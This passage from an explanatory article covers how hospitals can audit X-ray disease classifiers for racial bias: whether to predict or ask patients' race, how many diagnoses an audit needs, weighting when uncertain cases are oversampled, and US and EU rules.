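The main argument for using such predictions is that without them there is often no check at all. A disease classifier can pick up race from the image, so an auditor who estimates race is looking for an effect the classifier may already have on patients. The main concern in the Stanford brief is models that use race without anyone noticing, since radiologists often don't know a patient's race and so couldn't spot a pattern of bad decisions. But the brief recommends auditing models on data that include patients' racial identity, which supports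 recording race rather than estimating it.

Guessing a patient's race creates a sensitive record that the patient never agreed to and that could later influence care or leak. Race is self-reported, so if the guess differs from the patient's own answer, the guess is wrong. The software can also learn to detect something other than race. If one clinic has an old scanner and mostly Black patients, the software may learn to recognise the scanner, and a scanner problem would then appear in the audit as a racial gap.

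Removing racial information from a model isn't a reliable way to protect patients' privacy either. *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) studied attacks that work out whether a patient's X-rays were in a model's training data. How clearly the image features revealed a patient's sex, age or race was almost unrelated to how exposed that patient was, and the attacks worked just as well after most of the demographic information was erased. The design of the classifier mattered much more. On one set of features, the attack's AUROC was 0.91 against a small neural network and 0.69 against a simple linear classifier that detected disease equally well. The study tested disease classifiers, but a hospital that trains a race predictor on its own patients would probably be wise to keep it simple too.

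Asking patients their race is usually better than predicting it. The audit needs a diagnosis for every sampled patient anyway, so in many cases a question about race adds little work. The hospital can store the answers apart from the medical record and use them only for the audit. If a group is so small that a random sample would contain hardly any of its members, predicted race could help decide whom to ask. The hospital should delete the predictions once it has drawn the sample.

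### How many diagnoses does it take?

To tell an error rate of 10% from one of 15%, a hospital needs about 680 diagnosed patients in each group. This number gives it 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. It also assumes the usual 5% significance level, so that the test would report a gap one time in 20 if there were none. For error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number per group is roughly

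$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With 10% and 15%, this is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025 ≈ 680. If the smaller group makes up 5% of patients, a random sample has to include 680 / 0.05 = 13,600 people to contain that many of its members.

| Error rates | Patients per group | Random sample if one group is 5% of patients |
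|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 60 | 1,200 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 4,000 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 13,600 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 | 76,000 |

The hospital needs to diagnose only 1,360 of the 13,600 patients, 680 from each group, if it can find out their race or skin tone first. If it learns the group only at the time of diagnosis, it can use every patient it diagnoses. The larger comparison group makes the test more precise, so about 8,300 random patients, including 415 from the small group, are enough. With the skin-tone estimator from the earlier example, about 1,400 patients labelled "dark" would include 680 who really have dark skin.

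These numbers are for the overall error rate. The rate of missed disease can be measured only on patients who have the disease, so if one patient in ten has it, 13,600 becomes 136,000. Few hospitals could manage that alone, so several that use the same model would have to pool their results. Methods that combine a few hundred diagnoses with many unlabelled images can reduce the number, but the evidence so far does not show a tenfold reduction.

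### Why not diagnose only the uncertain cases?

A hospital that refers uncertain cases to doctors already has diagnoses for them, so it is tempting to use those for the audit. But this can reverse the result. Suppose the model is uncertain about a fifth of the patients in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, uncertain cases | 40% | 35% |
| Error rate, confident cases | 2.5% | 10% |
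| Error rate, all cases | 10% | 15% |

The model makes 50% more mistakes on group B than on group A, but an auditor who sees only the uncertain cases will conclude that it does slightly worse on group A. The 50% difference comes entirely from confident mistakes, none of which are in the auditor's sample.

The remedy is to include some confident cases and weight each case by how many patients it stands for. If $\pi_i$ is the chance that patient $i$ had of entering the sample, and $e_i$ is 1 when the model was wrong about that patient and 0 otherwise, the estimated error rate is

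$$\hat e = \frac{\sum_i e_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

For example, suppose each group has 1,000 patients, 200 of them uncertain cases. The hospital diagnoses a random half of the uncertain cases and a random tenth of the confident ones, which makes 100 and 80 patients per group. It would typically find 35 mistakes among the uncertain cases and 8 among the confident ones in group B, and 40 and 2 in group A. The raw error rates are then 43 out of 180 (24%) in group B and 42 out of 180 (23%) in group A, which almost hides the gap. Weighting corrects this by counting each mistake among the uncertain cases twice and each mistake among the confident cases ten times. The estimate is then 35 × 2 + 8 × 10 = 150 mistakes per 1,000 patients (15%) in group B and 40 × 2 + 2 × 10 = 100 (10%) in group A.

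Weighting works only if every patient had some chance of being chosen. If the hospital never samples confident cases, $\pi_i$ is 0 for all of them and no weight can correct for this. Low chances also make the estimate less precise, because each confident mistake in the example counts ten times and a few more or fewer would change the result a lot. The standard error for group B is about 2.8 points, slightly larger than the 2.7 points from diagnosing 180 of its patients at random. Sampling more uncertain cases makes an audit more precise only if most of the mistakes are among them. The hospital can't know this in advance for a new group, so a plain random sample is safer for a first audit.

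### Testing the gap on new patients

The hospital should confirm a suspected gap using different patients from the ones who led it to suspect the gap. If a model is wrong 10% of the time in all of 15 groups and the hospital diagnoses 100 patients in each, the worst group will typically show an error rate of about 15% by chance. This looks like the gap in the sample-size example, but it would disappear in a new sample.

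A hospital can test all 15 groups at once if it uses a stricter threshold for significance. Bissoto and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 15 tests, telling 10% from 15% then takes about 1,240 patients per group instead of 680. The hospital needs fewer patients if it uses the first round only to choose one suspect group, writes down the expected gap, and tests that group alone on new patients. The software can assign new patients to a discovered group by itself, but for a racial group the hospital has to ask patients their race.

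### What US and EU rules require or allow

In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, sex, age and other characteristics in health programmes that receive federal money (Federal Register, 2026). A 2024 rule applies the ban to tools that support decisions about patient care, including software. According to the American College of Radiology, the rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools, though future enforcement is unclear. Courts have since struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but Hylant's *Key Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Provisions Permanently Vacated Following Court Rulings* (2026) reported in July that other requirements were intact. In the EU, the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, added in July 2026, allows manufacturers and hospitals to process data on race or ethnic origin to detect and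 correct bias in high-risk AI systems. They may do so only when strictly necessary and when other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access, document the reasons, keep the data from other parties and delete them afterwards. A race predicted from an X-ray would presumably have to meet the same conditions. Hospitals are allowed but not required to check for bias under this article. Manufacturers of high-risk systems must look for bias, as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains, but the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply only from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.
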